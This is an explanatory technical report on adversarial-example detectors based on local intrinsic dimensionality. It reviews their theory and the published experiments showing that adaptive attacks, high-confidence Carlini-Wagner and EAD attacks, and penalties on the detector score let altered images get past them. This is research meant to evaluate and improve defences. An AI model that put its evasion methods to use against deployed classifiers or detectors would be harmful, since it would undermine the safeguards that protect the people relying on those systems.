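# Why adversarial-example detectors based on local intrinsic dimension fail against adaptive attackers, and what the later multi-scale versions show

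## Adversarial examples, detectors and the dimension score

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning classifier get it wrong. Most of the research deals with images, where the change can be too small for a person to notice. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, note that classifiers misread adversarial images far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial change.

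Some researchers try to train classifiers that label adversarially altered images correctly. Others leave the classifier unchanged and try to detect the altered images so that the system can reject them. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) proposed a detector of this kind in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*. It uses the distances between an image and its nearest neighbours to estimate local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), roughly the number of dimensions that the data seem to fill around a given point.

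### Budgets and norms

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, formally define an adversarial example. Suppose a classifier correctly assigns an image x to class c. Another image z is an adversarial example if the classifier assigns it to a different class, every pixel value in z lies in the permitted range, and d(x, z) ≤ ε, where d is a chosen measure of distance. The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Without a budget, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and still meet the definition.

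The distance is usually either the L2 norm or the L-infinity norm. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. L-infinity is the largest change to any single value. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, explain that limiting L-infinity lets each pixel change by up to the limit, however many pixels change.

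CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, illustrates the sizes involved. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, giving 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, sets the CIFAR-10 budgets at 8/255 (about 0.031) in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. An attacker who spends the whole L-infinity budget on all 3,072 values makes a change with an L2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the L2 budget, so ε is hard to interpret without knowing the norm.

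Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation of why a change as small as 0.031 per pixel can change the answer. It needs only a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If the attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The effect grows with n, while the L-infinity size of the change stays at ε. For a CIFAR-10 image at the usual budget, the sum can move by about 96m. Random noise mostly cancels out in the sum. Real networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply.

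### What a detector adds, and how to score one

A detector works alongside the classifier and decides whether to accept an image or reject it as adversarial. The attacker therefore needs an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. The detector typically computes a score from the image, or from its activations (the numbers the network's layers produce as they process the image), and rejects the image if the score crosses a threshold.

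The detection rate is the share of adversarial examples that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags by mistake. A looser threshold raises both, and a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate, so the two rates should be reported together. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested two detectors that other researchers had built by training neural networks on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, a dataset for which the detectors' designers had made no claims, a detection rate of 70% came with a false-positive rate of 40%.

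AUC, short for area under the curve, measures a detector's performance without requiring a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial example above a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect separation, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score clean examples above adversarial ones. Papers often give AUC as a percentage.

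AUC is also an average over the adversarial examples the experimenter happened to generate. If a detector scores 95% of the adversarial test images above every clean image and the other 5% below every clean image, its AUC is 0.95. But an attacker who can work out what the 5% have in common can produce images like them every time, and the detector will catch almost none of them.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

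The idea behind LID starts from volume. Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by four, and doubling the radius of a solid ball multiplies its volume by eight. In general the volume of an m-dimensional ball grows as r to the power m. Anyone who knows the volumes V₁ and V₂ at two radii r₁ and r₂ can therefore recover the dimension:

m = ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(r₂/r₁)

LID carries this over to data by putting probability in place of volume. Let F(r) be the probability that a randomly drawn data point lies within distance r of the point x. Let the two radii approach each other, and the formula above becomes

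LID at distance r = r · F′(r) / F(r)

where F′ is the slope of F. In words, it is the percentage by which the probability grows when the radius grows by one percent. The LID of x itself is the value that this expression approaches as r shrinks to zero. If the data fill an m-dimensional surface evenly around x, then F(r) is a constant times r to the power m, and the expression comes out as exactly m. Real data are less tidy, and their LID need not be a whole number.

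Nobody knows F for real images, so in practice one estimates LID from a sample. Find the k nearest neighbours of x and call their distances r_1 to r_k, with r_k the largest. The estimator that Ma and colleagues use, which they credit to Laurent Amsaleg and colleagues, is

LID(x) = −( (1/k) Σ log(r_i / r_k) )⁻¹

with natural logarithms and the sum running from i = 1 to k. The reasoning is short. If F grows as r to the power m, then −log(r/r_k) for a random point inside the radius r_k averages 1/m. So take the average of the logarithms, flip the sign, invert, and the result is an estimate of m.

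The two sets of neighbours below show how the dimension score behaves with k = 5. The farthest neighbour in each set is at distance 2.0, but one set is spread out and the other is bunched near the outer edge.

| Neighbour | Spread: distance | Ratio to farthest | Log | Bunched: distance | Ratio to farthest | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | −0.693 | 1.6 | 0.80 | −0.223 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.60 | −0.511 | 1.7 | 0.85 | −0.163 |
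| 3 | 1.4 | 0.70 | −0.357 | 1.8 | 0.90 | −0.105 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.80 | −0.223 | 1.9 | 0.95 | −0.051 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Average log | | | −0.357 | | | −0.108 |
| Estimated LID | | | 2.8 | | | 9.2 |

The dimension score is high when the distances from a point to its neighbours are similar. This is because the part of a ball within half its radius of the centre contains 1/8 of the volume in three dimensions but only 1/512 in nine. Nearly all points scattered evenly through a nine-dimensional ball therefore lie close to its surface, at almost the same distance from the centre.

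The 2018 detector measures distances between activations at one layer of the network, and it takes the neighbours from a random set of clean images, the reference batch. In this report, "LID score" means the estimate computed this way. The score differs from LID, which is a limit at zero distance, because it depends on k neighbours that may be some distance away. It is also noisy when k is small. Even on ideal data, its relative error is roughly one over the square root of k, or about 22% with twenty neighbours.

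### The attacks

Experiments on LID detectors use a few standard attacks, most of which rely on the network's gradient. An attacker who knows the network's weights can compute how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss (a measure of how wrong the classifier's answer is) and adjust the pixels accordingly.

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM, or FGM in Ma and colleagues' paper) shifts every pixel value by ε, in a single step, in whichever direction raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it. It is cheap, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that it underestimates how vulnerable a classifier is in the worst case.
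- The basic iterative method (BIM), from Kurakin and colleagues, repeats the FGSM step with a small step size and, after each step, clips the image back to within ε of the original.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) put forward as a stand-in for every attack that relies on gradients, works like BIM but usually starts from a random point within the budget.
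- The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW, or "Opt" in Ma and colleagues' paper) has no fixed budget. It searches for the smallest change that produces the wrong class, by minimising the squared L2 distance plus a term that falls as the wrong class gains on the others. One of its settings, the attack confidence κ, is the margin by which the wrong class must lead before the attack stops.
- DeepFool treats the network as if flat boundaries separated its classes, steps towards the nearest boundary, and repeats until the label changes.
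- EAD, the elastic-net attack, is a variant of Carlini-Wagner with an added penalty on the sum of the absolute pixel changes, which concentrates the change in fewer pixels.
- AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks built to measure the robustness of classifiers, with no settings for the user to tune.

Tests of later detectors rely on AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein put together after seeing many defences pass badly tuned tests and then break. It consists of two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, then FAB, which looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and finally Square Attack, which needs no gradients and only queries the classifier. In the *RobustBench* procedure, each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Croce and Hein applied the set to over 50 published models and, in all but one case, found lower accuracy under attack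 than the original papers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. They offered it as the minimum test for a new defence and said it was not the ultimate attack. It is still in common use, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) relies on it and calls it a popular benchmark.

AutoAttack, though, targets only the classifier, and an attack succeeds as soon as the classifier mislabels the image. Its objective doesn't include a detector, so detecting AutoAttack images shows only that a detector works against an attack that isn't designed to evade it.

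### Oblivious and adaptive attackers

An oblivious attack targets the classifier alone and ignores any detector. An attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is fully specified and with knowledge of it. In their 2017 paper on detectors, Carlini and Wagner call these two attackers "zero-knowledge" and "perfect-knowledge". They also consider an attacker who knows what kind of detector is in place but has no access to the trained copy. This attacker trains a substitute, defeats it, and hopes that the same images will work on the real system.

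Carlini and Wagner tested the two neural-network detectors mentioned above on MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits. Against oblivious Carlini-Wagner attacks, one detector caught 98.5% of adversarial images and the other caught 98%.

Carlini and Wagner then attacked each classifier and its detector together. One detector was already part of its classifier, as an extra output class meaning "adversarial", so they ran their usual attack on the whole network. The other was a separate network, so they combined it with the classifier into one function with the same kind of extra class, which scored highest exactly when the detector would have flagged the image, and attacked that function. Both attacks succeeded every time, and the average L2 change rose only slightly, from 2.05 without any defence to 2.26 and 2.31.

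The detectors had learned to recognise the images that a particular attack produces, not a property that every adversarial image must have. An oblivious test, in which the attacker doesn't know the detector exists, can't distinguish the two. The difference is decisive for a security claim because a real attacker can read the paper and change method. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that an attacker needs to find only one way through a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Oblivious tests are still worth running, because a detector that fails them will also fail against an attacker who knows about it, but passing them isn't enough to show that a detector is secure.

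A failed adaptive attack does not show that a detector is robust, because the attack may be poor. Gradient-based attacks need a loss function that rewards evading the detector and that gradient descent can optimise. Carlini and Wagner found that the obvious choice of loss often made a defence look much stronger than it was. Athalye and colleagues suggest running many attacks and counting the one that worked best for each image. An attacker needs only one attack to succeed, so averaging over attacks would understate the detector's weakness.

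## The 2018 detector and the case for it

Ma and colleagues presented their detector at ICLR 2018. Some detectors at the time measured density, meaning how closely clean examples surround a new one. Ma and colleagues showed how this can fail using an example with one clean point and one adversarial point. Each point has 50 nearby neighbours at an average distance of 0.19, and a standard density measure gives 0.92 for both. But the neighbours are arranged differently, and the estimated local intrinsic dimension (LID) is 1.53 for the clean point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

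### How the detector works

The detector needs a trained classifier, a supply of clean images, and an attack that can generate adversarial images for training.

1. Draw 100 clean images at random as the reference batch.
2. Run the attack on each of them to get 100 adversarial images. Then add random noise to the same originals to get 100 noisy images, with as much noise in each as the attack added to its adversarial counterpart.
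3. Pass all 300 images through the classifier and record the activations at every layer.
4. For each image and each layer, find the k images in the reference batch with the nearest activations, by L2 distance, and compute the LID score from those k distances. A clean image doesn't count as its own neighbour.
5. Repeat with more batches, then fit a logistic regression to the scores, with the adversarial images as positives and the clean and noisy images as negatives.

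A logistic regression multiplies each score by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. The CIFAR-10 classifier has 26 layers, counting the input and every pooling and dropout step, so the regression gets 26 scores per image. The noisy images are included because a classifier should tolerate random noise, and a detector that flagged every noisy photograph would be useless.

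Ma and colleagues chose k by cross-validation on the training images, trying values from 10 to 100. They settled on 20 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 30 for SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Each reference batch held 100 images, so the neighbours counted as nearest made up 20% or 30% of it. A batch of 1,000 gave better detection, but they used the smaller size for speed and accepted noisier scores.

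### Why the score should rise

The argument for the detector relies on the idea of a manifold, which is a flat or curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The argument has five steps, and Ma and colleagues measured only the last two.

- **Clean images lie on or near manifolds of low dimension.** This is a common assumption in machine learning, and they adopted it.
- **An attack pushes the image off its manifold.** The attack can change every pixel, so nothing keeps it to the few directions in which clean images vary. They took this from earlier papers.
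- **The neighbours of the altered image come from several manifolds.** The image is still close to its old manifold, so some neighbours will be there. But if nearly all of them were, they argue, the image would probably not be adversarial. This is an inference, and they offer no count of where the neighbours came from.
- **The LID score therefore rises.** They measured this. On CIFAR-10, at the classifier's last layer, adversarial images from the Carlini-Wagner attack had clearly higher scores than clean ones, while the scores of clean and noisy images were almost the same.
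- **A simple classifier can learn to recognise the rise.** They measured this too, with the AUC results below.

The argument about several manifolds looks weak given the batch size. A random batch of 100 images from ten classes has about ten images of each class, so the 20 nearest neighbours of any image, clean or adversarial, will usually include images from at least two classes. If each class has its own manifold, having neighbours from several manifolds can't distinguish adversarial images from clean ones, though the neighbours of adversarial images might be more evenly mixed.

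The argument doesn't need that step, because leaving the manifold is enough to raise the score. Suppose the neighbours lie on a flat surface and the attack lifts the image straight off it by a height h. A neighbour at distance s is then at distance √(s² + h²). The lift lengthens short distances proportionally more than long ones, so the distances become more alike. The five spread-out neighbours from the earlier example, at distances 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 2.0, gave a score of 2.8. A lift of 1.5 changes the distances to 1.80, 1.92, 2.05, 2.19 and 2.50, and raises the score to 5.4. A lift of 0.3 raises the score only to 2.9.

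So the score does not move much until the lift is comparable to the distances between neighbours. The Carlini-Wagner attack changed CIFAR-10 images by an average L2 distance of 0.37, which is tiny next to the distance between two different photographs. The score should therefore differ little at the input and more at later layers, once the network has amplified the change enough to alter its answer. Ma and colleagues found this pattern, with scores from a single layer separating adversarial images from the others only in the dense layers near the end of the network, and most clearly at the softmax layer, where the activations are the ten class probabilities.

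The flat-surface example also makes it unclear what the score estimates. Ma and colleagues take the true LID of an adversarial image to be the dimension of the adversarial region around it, but the detector measures distances only to clean images. A point off the manifold has no clean images within a small enough radius, so the limit that defines LID doesn't exist there. A high score can still be a useful sign that the distances are unusually similar, but LID theory doesn't guarantee that every adversarial image will score high.

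Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021), in *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, tried to supply the missing theory. They wrote that earlier work had explained the intuition without giving a theoretical justification. Their setup has a clean point a, the same point after the attack (b), and another clean point c that serves as a reference. Let s be the distance from b to a, let y be the larger distance from b to c, and let F(r) be the probability that a random data point lies within distance r of b. They prove, under certain smoothness conditions, that the LID of b lies between two bounds, both close to

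ln(F(y)/F(s)) / ln(y/s)

This is the two-radius formula for dimension, with probability in place of volume. As the attack moves the point further, s grows and the denominator tends to shrink, so they conclude that larger changes are associated with higher LID. They tested this on 50 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, moving each image in the direction chosen by a gradient attack. Both the bounds and the estimated LID rose as the images moved further.

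This supports the claim that a large enough displacement raises LID, but a detector needs a stronger claim. Weerasinghe and colleagues moved images by up to 2.5 times the distance to the reference point, and they acknowledge that real attackers keep their changes small to avoid detection. Their proof also assumes that F is positive at every distance from b, however small, which would be false for a point that has left the manifold.

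Better evidence that attacks push inputs off the manifold came from vision-language models, which represent images and text in a shared space. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the same layer-by-layer LID scores and logistic regression to detect attacks on these models. It also compared the embeddings (the vectors that represent images) of clean and adversarial images in CLIP, one such model. The adversarial embeddings were more concentrated in directions that clean embeddings rarely use, and the ten main directions of variation in the clean data reconstructed them less accurately. However, the attacks were designed to disturb the embeddings, so it isn't surprising that the embeddings were unusual.

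Researchers still don't treat the rise as settled. *GradID* (2025), which describes a detector based on the dimension of a network's gradients, calls it a "common hypothesis". For gradients, the paper hypothesizes instead that adversarial images have a lower intrinsic dimension than clean ones.

### Results on five attacks

Ma and colleagues trained one classifier per dataset and discarded the test images it misclassified. They used 80% of the remaining images to train the detector and 20% to test it, with equal numbers of clean, noisy and adversarial images in the test set. Unless stated otherwise, they trained and tested the detector on the same attack.

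Their five attacks were FGM, the Carlini-Wagner attack (which they call Opt), two versions of BIM, and JSMA. BIM-a stops as soon as the classifier gets the image wrong, while BIM-b always runs for 50 steps. JSMA repeatedly alters the two pixels with the most influence on the classifier's output until the label changes.

They compared LID with two scores from earlier work by Reuben Feinman and colleagues. Kernel density (KD) measures how close an image's activations in the last hidden layer are to those of clean images in the same class, with nearby images counting for much more than distant ones. Bayesian uncertainty (BU) measures how much the output varies when the network runs 50 times, each time with a random half of its activations switched off. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, with AUC in per cent.

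| Attack | Average L2 change | KD | BU | KD and BU together | LID | LID, trained on FGM only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGM | 2.74 | 64.92 | 70.53 | 70.40 | 82.38 | 82.38 |
| BIM-a | 0.48 | 68.38 | 81.60 | 81.33 | 82.51 | 82.30 |
| BIM-b | 3.39 | 98.70 | 97.32 | 98.90 | 99.78 | 91.61 |
| JSMA | 3.64 | 85.77 | 87.36 | 88.91 | 95.87 | 89.93 |
| Opt | 0.37 | 91.35 | 91.39 | 93.77 | 98.94 | 93.32 |

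The LID detector had the highest AUC in all fifteen combinations of dataset and attack. On MNIST its AUC ranged from 92.24 for JSMA to 99.83 for BIM-b, and on SVHN from 87.55 for BIM-a to 99.72 for BIM-b. Its lead over KD and BU together was between 10 and 15 points for FGM on every dataset, but only about one point or less for BIM-b, where the older scores already did well. Ma and colleagues therefore overstate the margins over the other scores when they describe them as large throughout.

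The noisy images make these results more convincing. Noise changed each of them as much as the attack changed its adversarial counterpart, so the detector wasn't just flagging altered images. Opt made the smallest changes in the table and was among the easiest attacks to detect, while FGM made changes seven times as large and was the hardest. Weerasinghe and colleagues' account, in which LID grows with the size of the change, can't explain this if size is measured in pixels. Size in the later layers may matter more, since a small change to the pixels can be a large one there.

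The last column of the table gives the results when Ma and colleagues trained the detector on FGM alone, the simplest attack, and tested it on the others after rescaling the test scores to fit the training data. Performance fell by at most about eight points compared with training on the attack being tested, and barely changed for BIM-a. They took this to suggest that different attacks lead to regions with similar dimensional properties. The result is evidence of generalisation, because a detector that had learned only features specific to FGM would have done much worse on Opt. But all five attacks are oblivious, so none is designed to keep the LID score low.

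In the same test, BU trained on FGM had an AUC of only 2.65% on BIM-b, so it nearly always rated a clean image as more likely to be adversarial than an adversarial one. Ma and colleagues suggest that the attack's 50 steps carry an image far past the boundary between classes, where the network is more certain than it is about clean images. The LID detector had an AUC of 91.61% on the same images.

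### An attack aimed at the score

Ma and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. They modified the Carlini-Wagner attack to minimise

‖x − x_adv‖² + α · ( ℓ(x_adv) + ℓ(LID(x_adv)) )

where x is the original image and x_adv the adversarial one. The first two terms do the same work as in the ordinary attack, and the last penalises a high LID score at the pre-softmax layer, just before the network converts its outputs into probabilities. For each attack, a search over values from 0.001 to a million set the constant α.

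Ma and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 clean images per dataset. Against a detector that used only the pre-softmax score, the attack failed on 100% of the MNIST images, 95.7% of the CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of the SVHN images. Against the full detector, which used scores from every layer, it failed every time on all three datasets. Carlini and Wagner had beaten kernel density with a similar change to the objective, so LID looked more robust by comparison. In their conference talk, Ma and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are difficult to generate in regions of low intrinsic dimension.

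The failure rates could also mean that adversarial images that evade the detector exist, but the attack was bad at finding them. It found them for about 43 of the 1,000 CIFAR-10 images when the detector used one layer. Subsequent work traced the failures to the gradient that the attack followed, as discussed in a later section.

The LID score has also had mixed results against adaptive attacks on newer models. When Hasanebrahimi and colleagues added a penalty on the score to an attack on one version of CLIP, the detector's AUC fell from 99.37 to 31.56, well below chance, on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs. On COCO, a similar set, it fell from 99.98 to 83.82. The attacker and the detector used different reference batches, so the attack didn't depend on knowing the exact neighbours. The Flickr30k result is hard to reconcile with their description of the detector as robust, which they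 base on their results overall.

### The authors' reservations

Ma and colleagues called the detector a proof of concept and said that their main goal was to characterise adversarial examples. They wrote that a pure defence would need stronger assumptions about the attacker. Athalye and colleagues, who included the method in their study of defences, also noted that it "was not proposed as a defense per se".

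They also said that they had run every attack with its default settings, including the confidence κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack, and hadn't searched for the strongest version. They claimed robustness only to the ordinary, low-confidence version of the Carlini-Wagner attack and left a detector for other confidence levels to future work.

By the time of the talk, Ma and colleagues had some results on this. They reported an AUC of 98.75 on CIFAR-10 with the confidence at 0 and 98.45 with it at 40. They had trained new classifiers for these experiments using batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations within the network, and said LID was more robust in such networks. The figures therefore don't show how well the paper's detector would perform against high-confidence attacks with its original classifiers.

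## High-confidence attacks that the detector misses

In 2018 two other groups tested the detector on attacks with the confidence setting, κ, above Ma and colleagues' default of zero. The detector missed most of their high-confidence images, even though neither group tried to evade it in these tests.

### What the confidence setting does

Just before the softmax layer, a classifier gives each class a number called a logit, and the class with the largest logit becomes its answer. Let t be the wrong class that the attacker wants, Z_t its logit, and Z_other the largest logit among the remaining classes. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

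‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max(Z_other − Z_t, −κ)

and c is a constant that balances the two terms.

The difference Z_other − Z_t is positive while some other class is ahead of class t, zero when they tie, and negative once t leads. The loss ℓ can't fall below −κ, so once t leads by κ, a bigger lead doesn't reduce ℓ any further and the attack only makes the change to the image smaller. If the attacker will accept any wrong class, κ applies to the best wrong class's lead over the correct one.

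The softmax turns a logit lead of κ into a probability ratio of e^κ. At κ = 0, the wrong class barely wins. At κ = 10, it is about 22,000 times as probable as the runner-up, and at κ = 40, more than 10^17 times. Carlini and Wagner call the images low-confidence at κ = 0 and high-confidence as κ grows.

High-confidence adversarial examples require somewhat more distortion. In one of Carlini and Wagner's MNIST tests, the attacker knew the classifier but had only a substitute for the detector. Low-confidence images that fooled the substitute also fooled the real detector 84% of the time. Raising the confidence increased this to 98% and made the average change to the image 28% larger, which Carlini and Wagner judged too small to see.

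Raising κ requires no knowledge of a detector. An attacker might do it only to make the images more likely to fool someone else's classifier, so a high-confidence attack can still be oblivious.

### Why confidence might lower the dimension score

Neither of the 2018 papers explains why κ should affect a score built from neighbour distances. A natural explanation starts from Ma and colleagues' claim that an adversarial image has neighbours from several manifolds. An image that has only just crossed the boundary between two classes may be about equally far from the images of both, and similar distances produce a high LID score. An image deep inside the wrong class may be close to that class's images and far from all the others, as a clean image of the class would be.

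To see how large the effect could be, consider a simplified case in which the reference batch contains ten images of each class and k = 20. At some late layer, an attacked image has ten neighbours from the wrong class, all at one distance, and ten from its original class, all at another distance. The attack moves the image in a straight line from the original class towards the wrong one.

| Position of the attacked image | Distance to wrong-class images | Distance to original-class images | LID score |
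|---|---|---|---|
| Just past the boundary | 2.9 | 3.1 | 30 |
| Further in | 2 | 4 | 2.9 |
| As deep as a clean image of the wrong class | 1 | 5 | 1.2 |

A clean image with ten neighbours of its own class at distance 1 and ten others at distance 5 also scores 1.2. The score uses only the distances, so it can't distinguish this image from the attacked one in the last row.

On this account, an ordinary Carlini-Wagner image stands out because it is close to a boundary, and most clean images are not. *ML-LOO* (2019), which proposes a different detector, drew the attack's confidence parameter κ at random from the odd numbers between 1 and 29 to produce adversarial images with confidence levels comparable to those of the originals. An image made with κ = 0 therefore has unusually low confidence, which would make it stand out even if it were not adversarial.

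Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly by recording the LID scores and the neighbours' classes as κ rises. The closest measurement is in *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks* (2022). At each layer of a network, it found the adversarial images' nearest neighbours among training images of the correct class and the predicted wrong class, and counted how many came from each. In the first layers, most neighbours usually belonged to the correct class. Under L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, almost all came from the wrong class after several layers. Under L2 attacks, the correct class often still had the majority near the last hidden layer.

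These counts support the idea that only some adversarial images end up surrounded by the wrong class. However, the experiment compared norms, not values of κ, and the count covered only two classes. The experiment also didn't measure whether the distances resembled those of a clean image, which the LID score depends on.

Two other results are less directly relevant. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) compared the internal representations of adversarial photographs with those of real ones. Many of the adversarial images were far from their original class, and the great majority were closer to the target class than the two classes typically are to each other. Carlini and Wagner, using the kernel density score on CIFAR-10, compared each test image with the closest adversarial image they could find. In 80% of cases the adversarial image had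 the higher density, meaning it fitted in with the wrong class better than the original did with its own. The boundary account doesn't easily explain this, because the changes were minimal and should have left the images near the edge of the class. Perhaps an image can be close to the boundary when measured by its logits but well inside the class when measured by its distances.

The clearest evidence that some detectors rely on closeness to the decision boundary comes from text classifiers. *ADDMU* (2022) notes that ordinary attacks stop as soon as the prediction changes. It tested two leading detectors on attacks that continued until the wrong class reached a set probability, and both did worse than random guessing. In the ordinary attacks they had caught, the top two classes were nearly tied. *ADDMU* concludes that the detectors were identifying examples near the boundary instead of adversarial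 examples. Neither detector was based on LID, so this is only a parallel to the LID case.

### An oblivious attack on CIFAR-10

Athalye and colleagues tested LID as a defence by attacking only the classifier. They used two detectors, one trained on Carlini-Wagner images, which they obtained from Ma and colleagues, and one they trained themselves on FGSM images. They then generated high-confidence adversarial images while minimising the L-infinity size of the change.

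With perturbations limited to ε = 0.015, about half the usual CIFAR-10 budget, the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%. The detector flagged 3% of the attacked images and 2% of the unmodified test images, which is only slightly better than flagging images at random. Roughly 95% of the attacked images fooled both the classifier and the detector.

The detector's strict threshold, which allowed only 2% false positives, can't account for much of its failure. If the scores of clean and attacked images followed bell curves of the same width, catching 3% of attacked images at this false-positive rate would imply an AUC of about 0.55, hardly better than chance.

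The paper's summary table gives the same defence a different accuracy, 5% at ε = 0.031. Accuracy under a given attack shouldn't rise when the budget doubles, since the larger budget allows every image that the smaller one does. The two figures may count different things. If the summary table counts a flagged image as a success for the defence, the 2% that the classifier got right and the 3% that the detector flagged add up to 5%. Athalye and colleagues don't say this, so the match could be a coincidence. Either way, the defence fails on at least about 95% of images.

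The experiment shows that the detector misses an attack that doesn't account for it, but it doesn't show that high confidence is the reason. Athalye and colleagues raised the confidence but also changed the norm from L2 to L-infinity, and the neighbour counts above suggest that the norm may matter a great deal. They also don't report the value of κ or, as a control, the detection rate for the same L-infinity attack at low confidence.

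FGSM is an L-infinity attack, so an unfamiliar norm doesn't fully explain why the detector trained on it failed. But that detector hadn't trained on high-confidence adversarial images, and it might have caught them if it had. Athalye and colleagues left open the broader question of whether a large LID is a fundamental characteristic of adversarial examples or a by-product of certain attacks.

### Changing only the confidence

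In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) ran the missing control experiment. They kept the attack and its norm fixed, varied κ from 0 to 40, and trained a new detector on the attack at each κ. This favours the defender, who would not normally know the attacker's settings.

The experiments used Ma and colleagues' own classifiers and default detector settings, with 1,000 correctly classified images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. An attack succeeded if the classifier assigned the altered image to any wrong class. The attacks were Carlini-Wagner and EAD, the elastic-net attack. EAD finds many successful images during its search and needs a rule for choosing which to keep. The table gives the results, as percentages, for the rule that minimises the full elastic-net penalty.

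| κ | CW, CIFAR-10: AUC | Detection rate | EAD, CIFAR-10: AUC | Detection rate | CW, MNIST: AUC | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.05 | 89.17 | 82.22 | 42.92 | 89.19 | 58.56 |
| 10 | 93.87 | 65.35 | 92.31 | 60.38 | 85.99 | 53.83 |
| 20 | 83.24 | 43.18 | 87.11 | 46.87 | 78.61 | 36.79 |
| 30 | 82.87 | 43.31 | 82.90 | 44.33 | 77.75 | 31.45 |
| 40 | 82.87 | 40.38 | 82.86 | 41.27 | 81.94 | 48.89 |

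On CIFAR-10, the detection rate for Carlini-Wagner images fell from 89.17% at κ = 0 to 40.38% at κ = 40. Since only κ changed, this is good evidence that higher confidence makes these images harder to detect. Nearly all of the fall came before κ = 20, which roughly fits the boundary account. Once an image is as far inside the wrong class as a typical clean image, raising the confidence further shouldn't make it much harder to detect.

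The AUC fell too, but it levelled off near 83%, so the scores of high-confidence images still differed from those of clean images. This failure is much milder than the one Athalye and colleagues found. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a detector with an AUC of 83% would catch about 24% of adversarial images at a false-positive rate of 2%, compared with the 3% that Athalye and colleagues observed. Training on the right attack and confidence probably explains some of the gap, and the change of norm may explain some too.

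Lu and colleagues don't report false-positive rates, so their detection rates are hard to interpret on their own. A 40% detection rate would be poor if the detector wrongly flagged 5% of clean images, and worthless if it wrongly flagged 40%. The AUC figures show that the second case doesn't hold in general, but they don't show what threshold each detector used. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review that tested several detectors, reports a high false-positive rate for LID on every dataset except MNIST when the detector was trained on attacks such as PGD or Carlini-Wagner.

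In the table, higher confidence doesn't always make detection harder. On MNIST, the detection rate for Carlini-Wagner images rose from 31.45% at κ = 30 to 48.89% at κ = 40. The rate recovered in the same way for both versions of EAD, so the rise probably isn't noise.

The other exception is EAD on CIFAR-10, where the detector caught only 42.92% of images at κ = 0 and did better at κ = 10. The κ = 0 images have low confidence, so they should have been near the boundary and easy to catch. The result also depends on how EAD chooses its final image. When Lu and colleagues selected it by the sum of absolute changes alone, the AUC at κ = 0 rose from 82.22 to 93.85, even though the attack was otherwise the same. They report no error bars, so it isn't clear how reliable this comparison is. If the results hold, being near the boundary isn't enough to make an adversarial image detectable.

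The results also conflict with a talk in which Ma and colleagues reported that the AUC on CIFAR-10 barely changed between κ = 0 and κ = 40. They had trained new classifiers with batch normalisation for those experiments, while Lu and colleagues used the original ones. The effect of confidence may therefore depend on the network, but nobody has compared the two kinds of classifier under otherwise identical conditions.

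### Training on several confidence levels

A defender who doesn't know κ could train the detector on a range of values. Lu and colleagues tried this with images from all five settings together, which gave the detector five times as many adversarial examples. The detection rate stayed below 45% for every attack, every κ and both datasets. For Carlini-Wagner images on CIFAR-10, it dropped from 89.17% to 44.58% at κ = 0, and at κ = 40 it was 41.65%, about the same as before. Training on the mixture greatly reduced detection of low-confidence images and barely improved it for the others.

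Lu and colleagues found this surprising and didn't explain it. A likely reason is that the detector is so simple. Logistic regression gives each layer's LID score a single weight, so a higher score at a given layer either always raises or always lowers the estimated probability that an image is adversarial. If low-confidence adversarial images have unusually high scores at the late layers and high-confidence ones have normal or low scores there, no single set of weights will work well for both. A more flexible classifier might do better with the same scores, but Lu and colleagues didn't try one.

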